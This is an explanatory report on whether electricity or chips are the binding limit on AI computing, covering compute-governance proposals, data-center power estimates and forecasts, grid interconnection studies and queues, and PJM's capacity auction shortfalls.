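# Electricity and chips as rival limits on AI computing

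## What a data center needs, and why AI strategists bet on chips

In the summer of 2026, the British company Nscale had money, planning permission, Microsoft as its main customer and an agreed 90-megawatt grid connection for a £2 billion AI data center at Loughton, in Essex (The Next Web, *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*). The site was to hold more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. By October, Nscale knew the power would not arrive until the 2030s, and Microsoft had withdrawn (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026).

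An AI data center is an industrial building that uses chips and electricity to perform computation. Since 2023, the companies that build data centers have run short of one or the other at different times. Which shortage is worse also matters for policy, because the best-developed proposals for governing AI work by controlling who gets chips, as does the main policy the United States has used to slow Chinese AI. Those proposals took shape when it seemed that chip owners could simply order the electricity they needed.

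### From the power plant to the chip

The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw images on screens but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A leading AI model needs thousands of chips working together, so a data center needs a very fast network to connect them. It also needs industrial-scale cooling, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. People in the field call the chips' combined processing capacity "compute". Developers use it for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which means running the finished model for its users.

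Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power used over time, so a data center that draws 90 MW around the clock uses about 0.79 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. The distinction matters because a data center needs its megawatts at every hour, including the hottest afternoon of the summer, and a region with plenty of energy over the year may still have no power to spare at that hour. Engineers call a customer's demand on the grid its "load" and the production of electricity "generation". The two have to match from second to second, and a grid operator, such as PJM in the US mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest or ERCOT in most of Texas, keeps them matched.

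High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity over long distances from power plants. A substation near the data center lowers the voltage, and the data center takes its supply at a point of interconnection. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the losses between that point and the chips. Distribution wiring loses 2 to 3 percent of the imported energy. An uninterruptible power supply, a set of converters and batteries that keeps the site running during an outage until backup generators take over, loses another 2 to 4 percent of what passes through it. Power supplies in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, then lose 4 to 6 percent. Finally, regulators on the circuit boards lose 8 to 12 percent as they lower the voltage to less than one volt for the chips.

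Data centers also need energy for cooling. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that enters the facility divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a sixth of the facility's energy goes to cooling and to electrical losses outside the servers. If losses inside the servers fall in the middle of their ranges, about 71 percent of the energy the site buys reaches processors, memory and networking parts. "Facility power" means the total power the site draws, including all of these losses and cooling, and the grid connection has to cover it.

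The rated capacity of US power plants overstates how much electricity they can be relied on to supply. Rated capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But grid operators plan around what a plant is likely to deliver when demand peaks. The grid operator PJM credits nuclear plants with 95 percent of their rating, coal with 84, gas with 78, onshore wind with 34 and solar with 13. CSIS applied those factors to the whole country, which it acknowledges is a rough adjustment, and found that dependable capacity had stayed flat or even fallen because wind and solar had replaced closed coal plants.

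A region can have plenty of energy but almost no firm power available where somebody wants to build. As Mughees and colleagues point out, a state's generation surplus does not show that a particular connection point can safely supply a large campus. That depends on the limits of nearby transmission lines, on transformers, and on how other equipment in the area behaves during a disturbance.

The "binding limit" is the input whose shortage sets how much computing runs. Suppose an operator owns N chips, each of which needs p kilowatts of facility power, at a site that can draw P kilowatts. The number of chips that can run is the smaller of N and P/p. With 20,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each and only 30 megawatts available, 15,000 run and 5,000 sit idle. Power is the binding limit, so buying another 5,000 of these chips would not increase computing. With 50 megawatts, all 20,000 could run, and the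 number of chips would become the binding limit.

The answer also depends on how widely one draws the boundary. Loughton has no power, but Nscale and Microsoft are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, so a limit that stops one site may only move a company's computing somewhere else. (Nor does Loughton prove that the grid cost Nscale its customer. Microsoft declined to comment, and Reuters gave no reason for the withdrawal, as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).)

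### The case for chips

The idea of governing AI through compute goes back at least to 2018, when Tim Hwang highlighted it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough statement of the idea, credits him as among the first to do so. Compute is one of only a few ingredients through which someone could influence AI. In 2020 Ben Buchanan grouped it with data and algorithms as the "AI triad", and one can add the talented people who put them together.

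Compute stood out partly because it seemed to matter so much. The amount used to train notable AI systems had been doubling about every six months since 2010, and over thirteen years it grew by a factor of 350 million. In 2019 the machine-learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued that simple methods that could make use of more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge. The following year Jared Kaplan and colleagues published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. If those laws held, a government that could influence who had compute could influence who built the most capable systems.

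Chips also had a practical attraction, since they are physical objects that a government can stop at a border. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them for next to nothing once they are published. Sastry and colleagues break this advantage of chips down into four properties.

Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place. That place is hard to hide, since it is the size of several football fields, has heavy cooling equipment, and leaves permit records. By one estimate, only about 140 data centers worldwide were above roughly 100 MW in 2023. But an operator could build underground or inside another industrial plant, and most large data centers do ordinary computing, so finding one does not reveal whether anyone is training AI there.

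Computing power is also *excludable*, meaning that a chip's owner can keep others from using it by refusing to sell it or by cutting off customers who rent it over the internet. Two users also cannot use the same processing capacity at the same time. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, and access to it is harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

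Chips, unlike talent, are *quantifiable*. An inspector can count them, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a regulator can set a threshold in operations per second and check whether a cluster exceeds it.

Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs. New entrants need decades and billions of dollars, so supply responds slowly to demand. For comparison, each of the goods that the international Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

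Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and no other input gets a single "high". The ratings are judgments, not the result of a formal scoring method, but the ranking is hard to dispute for the inputs they compared. They derive three uses for compute from this ranking: seeing who is developing advanced AI, steering capacity toward some developers and away from others, and enforcing rules. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield restated the case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), citing feasibility as the reason.

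By then the US government had been acting on similar reasoning for more than a year. On October 7, 2022, it barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, and placed strict controls on the equipment and software for making advanced chips. It updated the rules in October 2023. The aim was to slow a rival's technological and above all military progress rather than to make AI safe, but the method relies on the features described above. Officials can restrict data-center chips based on their measured performance without restricting gaming chips, and they can work through a handful of suppliers. The export controls remain the main policy based on the view that controlling chips is the way to control AI.

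### Where electricity comes into the argument

The 2024 paper mentions electricity several times, nearly always as an aid to something else. It helps with detection because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would, by the paper's calculation, draw more than 25 MW, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A footnote on excludability mentions that a chip's holder could shut others out, crudely, by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Another suggests that monitoring energy use could help expose an intruder.

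In discussing how to widen access to AI, Sastry and colleagues observe that many countries of the Global South may lack large-scale power generation and transmission, and that simply reserving chips for them would probably be a poor policy for now. They are conceding that chips can't compute without power, but they treat this only as an obstacle for poorer countries, not for Virginia or Essex.

The paper's comparison of inputs leaves out electricity. Its section on what could weaken compute governance covers better algorithms and hardware, dangerous models that need little compute, and smuggling and other evasion, but not a shortage of power. On what might eventually stop the growth of training compute, the paper discusses the slowing improvement of chips and spending, which on past trends would reach about 2.2 percent of US GDP for a single system in 2032. A year or so later, CSIS also named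 three inputs to AI, but it listed electricity instead of algorithms, alongside chips and data.

### The premise

The chip strategy therefore assumes that whoever controls chips controls how much AI computing runs, because everything else can be bought. Its proponents did not say this so bluntly. They come closest when they describe a legal cap on the number of AI chips produced each year as setting a "theoretical upper bound" on the compute available. That is a cap on N in the formula above. It is a real upper bound, but it affects how much computing runs only if there is enough power to run more chips than the cap allows.

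This assumption was reasonable at the time. Chips were scarce, and even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. A large computing cluster drew 25 or 30 MW, which was a small load for a power grid. US electricity consumption had hardly grown since 2007, so few people outside the power industry had reason to wonder whether the grid could supply a large new customer.

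CSIS wrote in 2025 that electricity had replaced chips as the binding constraint on American computing, and that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power to run the chips they already owned. The paper takes this strong claim as a starting premise. Its main support is that developers had come to care more about "speed-to-power", the time it takes a site to get usable electricity, than about the price of electricity or access to land. This is decent evidence that power was hard to get where developers wanted it, but weaker evidence that more power would have increased the total amount of AI computing with the same chips.

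If the claim is right even for some countries and some years, it weakens some chip policies more than others. Denying a developer all chips would still work, because it can't run anything without them, however much electricity it has. But a company that cannot power a fifth of its chips loses no computing when a tenth are taken away, and an ally whose grid has no spare capacity gains none by buying more. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, but those figures are shares of the computing that actually runs only if the owners can power their chips.

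Money can buy electricity, transformers, gas turbines and transmission lines, but only after a wait. Chip factories also take years to build. The bet on chips therefore depends on whether someone who has them can get the power to run them before the wait for power limits how much AI computing there is.

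## How much electricity AI computing draws

An Nvidia H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the US power industry. That is the most the chip should draw at full load. To work out how much power to request from a utility, a developer has to multiply the rating by the number of chips and by an overhead factor for everything around the chip.

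### From one chip to 100 megawatts

Epoch AI calculated the overhead from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it, because it also contains ordinary processors and internal networking. Switches between the servers, and the machines that manage them, multiply the total by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4. The whole facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 40 percent of the total.

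In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie gives GPUs a larger share, 50 to 60 percent, in the biggest data centers. The two figures may differ largely because Epoch AI's is a share of power at peak demand, while Ritchie's is a share of energy, and cooling systems rarely work as hard as they do on the hottest day. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US facilities serving AI equipment had an average PUE of only 1.145 in 2024. Using that value instead of 1.4 lowers the multiplier to 2.0 and raises the GPUs' share to half. The higher multiplier is the right one for sizing a grid connection.

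Suppose a site has 100 MW of facility power and its owner fills it with H100s. With the multiplier rounded to 2.5, each chip needs 700 × 2.5 = 1,750 watts:

100,000,000 W ÷ 1,750 W ≈ 57,000 chips

How long would they take to train a leading model? Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent training run at around 10^26 operations. The least certain input is each chip's useful speed, which depends on how well the software keeps thousands of chips busy. Assume 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

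57,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 4.4 million seconds, or about 51 days

At 3 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would take 68 days.

A developer with a deadline can do the same arithmetic in reverse. Finishing in 30 days would take about 96,000 chips and 169 MW, while finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and 51 MW. The energy is the same in every case, about 0.12 TWh. A shortage of power therefore makes a single training run take longer, and stops it only if the developer can't wait.

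The conversion can be checked against Colossus, the Memphis data center where Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s. Its peak capacity was around 150 MW, according to EPRI, or about 1,500 watts per chip. A multiplier of 2.5 would have predicted 175 MW. At Colossus's ratio, 100 MW would run 67,000 H100s. The rule of thumb is therefore off by about a sixth, which is tolerable when the totals double in a year or so.

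### Present totals

Epoch AI applies the same conversion to the whole industry. It takes quarterly sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, multiplies the number of each type by its rated power, and multiplies again by 2.5. The chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 come to about 30 GW. New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW and that of the Netherlands is 19 GW. (The estimate leaves out small manufacturers, and Epoch AI extrapolated part of the last quarter from earlier growth.)

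This figure is the power the chips would need if they all ran at once at full load. Because it is based on sales, it also includes any chips that nobody had switched on, so it can't be used to determine how much computing a lack of power has prevented.

Epoch AI also counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) delivered by late 2025. Dividing 30 GW by that number gives 2,000 watts each, fairly close to the 1,750 in the example. This suggests that neither figure is badly wrong, although both come from the same group and so aren't independent.

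Annual energy is harder to pin down. If 30 GW ran flat out for a year, it would use 263 TWh. That is more than half of the 485 TWh that all the world's data centers used in 2025, a figure from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. AI's real consumption must have been well below 263 TWh, since many of the chips arrived during the year and servers spend part of their time idle. Smith and colleagues model a server's average draw like this:

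average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80 percent utilization. For inference servers, which answer users, they assume 20 percent by 2030, because operators have to buy enough of them for the busiest hour. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. If a busy server draws its full rating, a training server then averages 84 percent of that rating and an inference server only 36 percent. There is little evidence for these inputs. The idle figure comes from laboratory measurements. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that it could be as high as 50 percent in commercial use, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20 percent figure.

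Data centers still use a modest share of all electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers of every kind used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total. Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh that IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives for global consumption. Ostrovsky puts AI alone at a few percent of US consumption in mid-2026, less than lighting (8 percent) or air conditioning (12 percent).

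### Why better chips have not reduced demand

The power needed to train a leading model has been doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, even though the energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by about 40 percent a year. If developers had kept training models of the same size at the same pace, that improvement would have cut the power they needed by 29 percent a year. Instead they have roughly quadrupled the computation in their largest runs every year. EPRI relates the trends in a simple formula:

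growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while chips have become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year. Training runs have also been getting about 26 percent longer each year, which spreads the work out and reduces the power needed. Power draw has therefore grown about 2.3 times a year, or 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster drawing 22 MW, and two years later Colossus drew 150 MW, about seven times as much.

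The largest single sites show the same pattern. Since mid-2024, the record for the power of the computing equipment in one AI data center has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven. At those rates, power grows 2.3 times and computing 3.3 times each year. The ratio of the two, 1.43, almost exactly matches the improvement in chip efficiency. Builders of the largest sites have used all of that improvement to get more computing, and have also more than doubled the power each year. Efficiency and power have risen together in individual chips too. Nvidia's B200 does about 60 percent more work per watt than the H100, but it also has a higher rated power, at 1,000 watts.

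Developers behave this way because larger training runs have kept producing better models, so when each operation costs less, they have reason to buy more of them. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention with a model that matched Meta's Llama 3 405B using about a tenth of the training compute. Even after this efficiency gain, all of the largest US cloud companies announced substantial increases in AI investment for 2025, according to EPRI.

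Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent in 2025, even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning at length, or working through a long task autonomously can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The major providers also reported three times as many active users as a year earlier.

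AI labs also have little energy left to save by moving to more efficient data centers. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that companies once saved a lot of energy by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms into modern cloud data centers, whereas AI labs start in modern ones. The PUE of 1.145 supports his point, because eliminating all the energy used for cooling and power distribution would save such a facility only 13 percent.

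Efficiency matters more where power is the binding limit. An owner who replaced H100s with B200s would get about 60 percent more computing from the same 100 MW, assuming the same overhead.

### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training runs would each need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. They assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year and that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 percent a year, with the higher figure allowing for a move to less precise arithmetic. They expected runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year, since many already last more than 100 days and developers in a fast-moving field want results sooner. Under these assumptions, the power needed for the largest runs grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the range for 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, while the largest US power plant generates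 about 7 GW. Developers could split a run between sites, and EPRI and Epoch AI didn't test whether anyone could supply that much power.

The same paper projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, or about 4 percent of the country's present generating capacity. The starting point now looks too low, because the projection put half of the world's AI capacity in the United States, and half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated for the end of 2025 is 15 GW. Growth from 15 GW to 50 GW by 2030 would take only 27 percent a year. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. By comparison, all of US industry averaged 120 GW in 2025. A higher forecast from RAND, a US research organization, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), is for up to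 327 GW worldwide by 2030 if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially.

The International Energy Agency's central projection is more moderate and has changed little. In April 2025, the agency expected the world's data centers to use 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total consumption (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025). Its November 2026 World Energy Outlook projects about 1,000 TWh, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which reflects governments' present policies rather than a goal. It would be about 3 percent of the 33,600 TWh that the agency forecasts the world will consume in 2030 (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand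 set to surge through 2030*).

Smith and colleagues expect data centers in the United States to use 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. This is hard to reconcile with the projection of 1,000 TWh for the world. For both to be right, the US share of data-center electricity would have to rise from about 46 percent in 2024 to 65 percent.

The two forecasts probably differ partly because they make different assumptions about how much of the new computing equipment will get power in time. Smith and colleagues start from forecasts of chip and server shipments, assume that the equipment gets installed and switched on, and deliberately leave out any change in the availability of grid power. They also assign all of the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, to the United States because they lack data on where the chips go. The IEA judges that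 shortages of electrical equipment, grid connections and chips have made the faster near-term scenarios less likely. It expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate.

Forecasts of electricity use can differ widely even when they assume the same shipments. If AI servers that answer users are busier than Smith and colleagues assume, and AI servers draw more power when idle than assumed, the US figure for 2030 rises to 782 TWh with the same machines. If AI chips last four years instead of five, the figure falls to 590 TWh. The shipment forecasts are also unstable. Recent editions cut the expected number of AI chips in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more power-hungry chips.

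The same forecast can also yield different gigawatt figures, depending on whether they measure average draw or grid connections. An annual total of 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues calculate that it would require 148 GW of grid connections, because data centers use only about half the capacity they request and keep the rest for redundancy and maintenance.

### The case that demand is overstated

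In May 2025 the energy analyst Amory Lovins argued that the boom could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unneeded construction. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, begins with a precedent. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. (Data centers' actual share in 2023 was 4.4 percent.)

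He makes three main arguments. First, national figures showed little sign of a surge. US grid electricity fell in 2023 and rose 2 percent in 2024, and most of the alarm came from extrapolating from a few crowded places such as Northern Virginia. Second, AI's technical efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year, while nobody knew how much AI people would pay for. Third, many proposed data centers would never be built. By February 2025 the Texas grid operator ERCOT had requests to connect 99 GW of new loads of all kinds, up from 41 GW a year earlier and more than its record peak demand of 85.5 GW.

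The efficiency argument has held up worst since then. Energy per task fell even faster than Lovins said, but AI data centers still used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

He was closer on proportions. He expected data centers to account for 5 to 10 percent of the growth in world electricity use up to 2030, and IEA's figures imply about 8 percent in 2025. For the United States, he thought data centers could plausibly account for a quarter of the growth, while common forecasts put their share at half to three-quarters. Smith and colleagues estimate a third for 2024 to 2030, but only because they use a forecast in which all other demand rises by 24 percent. That forecast comes from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. US electricity use is still growing slowly, at close to 2 percent in 2026, and data centers are leading that growth, according to IEA's *Electricity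 Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether his warning about overbuilding was right, since the plants and data centers are mostly unfinished. The IEA also expects some of the projects to fail, and notes that the pace depends on investors continuing to believe in the returns. But a speculative project can cause trouble even if it never draws power, because its connection request looks much like a real one and a utility has to decide whether to build for it.

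## Why a grid connection takes years

A utility that receives a request for 500 MW has to find out whether the lines and transformers around the site could carry the extra power when the grid is most strained, even with one of them out of service. If they couldn't, the parties involved have to design the additional equipment, agree on who pays for it, buy it and build it.

### Following a 500 MW request

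In PJM's territory, the developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines, usually the local utility, rather than to PJM. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, says in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that these companies run their own studies and set their own requirements, and only some have written special procedures for large loads. The application gives the location, the power needed and a schedule for reaching full demand. A utility can reject an application for missing information, but a complete one can get through even if the project will probably never happen.

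Utility engineers then add the load to a power-flow model, which simulates how electricity divides among the lines of a network. In an ordinary network nobody can send power down a chosen line. It spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths that impede it least. For each line, the engineers calculate:

flow after connection = existing flow + (distribution factor × new load)

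The distribution factor is the fraction of the new load's power that travels over a given line. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 900 MW, feed the substation where the developer wants to connect. At the summer peak, existing customers draw 600 MW, or 300 MW per line. The new 500 MW load would split evenly, so each line's distribution factor is 0.5 and each would carry 300 + (0.5 × 500) = 550 MW, well below its limit.

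But the engineers must also assume that one line has failed. The other line then has to carry all the power, so its distribution factor rises to 1 and its flow to 600 + 500 = 1,100 MW, which is 200 MW over its limit. The utility can therefore promise the new customer only 300 MW until it adds transmission capacity.

On a mild day, when the existing customers draw perhaps 350 MW, a single line could carry the full 850 MW. The overload happens only if a line fails during one of the few hours of very high demand, which might not occur for years. Engineers plan for it because an overloaded line can disconnect automatically, shifting its power to neighboring lines, which may then overload too. They call this rule N-1 because the network must keep working with any one of its N components out of service, including power plants and transformers as well as lines.

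For this reason, a grid operator can refuse a new load even when the grid has spare energy on most days. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the Texas grid's capacity sat unused for half of 2024, but that capacity doesn't help a customer who wants guaranteed power during the other hours. A data center that agreed to drop to 300 MW whenever the lines were short of capacity could connect without the upgrade in the example, and some grid operators have started to offer connections on such terms.

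The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, requires up to three studies of a large load beyond the power-flow study that checks for overloads. These may include a simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. SPP also wants to be able to disconnect the load remotely, and it lets demand rise or fall by no more than 20 MW a minute, so a 500 MW data center would need at least 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. A site that passes the power-flow study can still fail to meet these other requirements, in which case its owner has to change the equipment or the way it operates.

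The next step is to design the upgrade, such as a third line into the substation, and decide who pays for it. In PJM, the transmission owner designs local upgrades and other interested parties can comment. PJM checks only that the project would not harm the reliability of the wider system. The owner recovers the cost from the customers in its zone. If the new load contributes to a problem that needs a large regional line, PJM spreads half the cost across all its zones in proportion to their demand and assigns the other half using distribution factors like those above.

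Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the zone that includes Northern Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that average, a 500 MW customer would account for $600 million. If a utility builds equipment for a data center that never opens, other customers pay for it. A careful utility therefore asks for financial guarantees before it orders equipment, and negotiating them can delay even a developer who fully intends to build.

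Once the parties have signed, the utility orders transformers, cables and switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty part of the network). Manufacturers build large transformers to order. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency found that buyers were waiting up to four years for them and two to three years for cables, nearly twice as long as in 2021. High-voltage switchgear has also been in short supply. A utility could shorten the wait by ordering before it has a firm customer, but it would take on the risk that the guarantees are meant to remove.

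Construction of new lines requires state regulators to approve the routes, and landowners often object to them. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that delayed transmission upgrades have significantly affected how much power PJM can count on moving into the Northern Virginia area at times of stress. The last step is energization, when engineers test the protective equipment and the site starts to draw power, often in stages. An agreement doesn't guarantee that this happens on time, as Nscale found at Loughton.

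In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, told developers that a data center over 100 MW could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In 2025 the energy think tank Ember put the average wait in Europe's established hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) at seven to ten years. A developer can put up the building itself in 12 to 18 months, according to the investment newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026).

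### The other queue

The utility in the example could build its third line and still not have enough electricity for it to carry. New power plants have their own connection queue, and in most of the country the regional grid operator runs it under rules that FERC approves. This queue has better data than the one for data centers, whose requests go to many separate utilities.

According to Works in Progress, the median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from the first request to a signed agreement was 34.2 months. The two 2023 figures cover different sets of projects, so the comparison isn't exact, but they suggest that paperwork and studies took up more than half of the wait and construction most of the rest.

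The procedure for power plants resembles the one for loads. The operator models the grid at peak demand with the new plant added, estimates the cost of the upgrades and gives the developer a quote. If the developer goes ahead, the operator works out the physical connection and gives a second quote. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came after the first study, partly because developers have no good way to find out what a connection will cost without applying for one.

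Grid operators traditionally studied projects in the order they applied. Regulators chose that system in the early 2000s, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity and the main worry was that utilities would favor their own power plants over those of independent companies. First come, first served seemed fair, and applying cost almost nothing.

Studying connection requests in order works badly when capacity is scarce, because each study depends on the ones before it. Suppose a wind farm is first in the queue and needs a new $60 million power line, which a solar farm behind it could also use. The operator adds the line to its model and tells the solar farm that it needs no upgrades. If the wind farm then withdraws, the operator has to study the solar farm again and may ask it to pay the $60 million. The solar farm may then withdraw too, leaving the third project with the same problem. In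 one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running.

Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Some had applied before they had any customers, and others had submitted the same project at several locations to see which would be cheapest. This makes sense for each developer, because a place in line is valuable and a spare one costs little. But the extra requests make the line longer, which gives every developer more reason to apply early and file several requests. In every US grid, the generating capacity waiting to connect now exceeds peak demand.

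Data center developers do the same. By October 2025 they had requested 143.5 GW from ERCOT for data centers alone, well above the total for all large loads eight months earlier. Their duplicate requests cause a different problem, because they can inflate demand forecasts. If a company asks three utilities for 500 MW each but plans to build only one data center, all three may include the load in their forecasts, and the region then plans for 1,500 MW.

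It is hard to know how much of the forecast demand is real. In January 2026 the board of PJM (2026) called for better screening of duplicate requests and more review by states and third parties. PJM's forecast that month already included some improvements, which lowered expected peak demand in 2030 by only 875 MW. PJM still expects its peak to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centers. The small correction could mean either that PJM had already removed most of the speculative projects or that its checks don't yet catch them.

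Grid operators have been reforming the plant queue for several years. The biggest change is to study projects in batches, called clusters, and split the cost of common upgrades among them, so one withdrawal affects the others less. Operators have also raised deposits and now ask for proof that the developer controls the land, an approach they call "first-ready, first-served". FERC accepted PJM's version in November 2022, and PJM began moving to it in July 2023, once it had worked through enough of the old backlog (PJM, 2025).

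Developers submitted 811 proposals in PJM's first full batch under the new rules, and 715 passed the initial screening, as Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports. Those 715 total 201.5 GW, about half of it gas, and PJM aims to finish studying them in one to two years, which would be a real improvement. But the screening removed only one proposal in eight, and the remaining projects add up to almost as much as all the generating capacity now in PJM's territory, which suggests that many of them are still speculative.

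The results so far are mostly procedural. In June 2026 the industry group Advanced Energy United found that grid operators had made significant progress on reform, but it had no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*). In November FERC approved a plan by MISO, which operates the grid in a region stretching from Minnesota to Louisiana, to speed up its studies of older batches of connection requests. These batches contain about 125 GW of generation and storage that would otherwise have faced further delays (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

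### Why high prices brought so little new supply

PJM has a market meant to get more power plants built when its region is short of them. Besides paying owners for the electricity their plants generate, PJM pays them to promise that the plants will be available in a particular future year. It forecasts peak demand for that year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction in which owners offer their plants' dependable capacity at a price. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and every successful bidder receives the same price, set where supply meets demand. A shortage should raise that price and attract builders.

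In July 2026, the price in PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2028 hit its legal ceiling of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of what it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows for one supply shortage in ten years (PJM, 2026). This was the second auction in a row in which the whole region fell short, which had never happened before. PJM now expects to run with a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of its 20.6 percent target, though this doesn't make blackouts certain.

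New plants (317 MW) and upgrades to old ones (208 MW) supplied only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, or about 0.4 percent. They had supplied 774 MW in the previous auction and 2,669 MW in the one before that. The amount PJM needed rose by 3,613 MW in a year. The capacity it bought rose by a similar amount, but mostly because PJM gave existing plants more credit for their reliability, coal plants converted to gas, and plants that had skipped the previous auction came back.

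The price ceiling is the most obvious possible cause. State governors pushed for it to protect customers, and PJM calculated that without it the price would have been $554.72, adding $13.3 billion to the cost. The ceiling kept that price signal from reaching investors. It also obscured that capacity was scarcest around Chicago, where the price would have reached $776.69.

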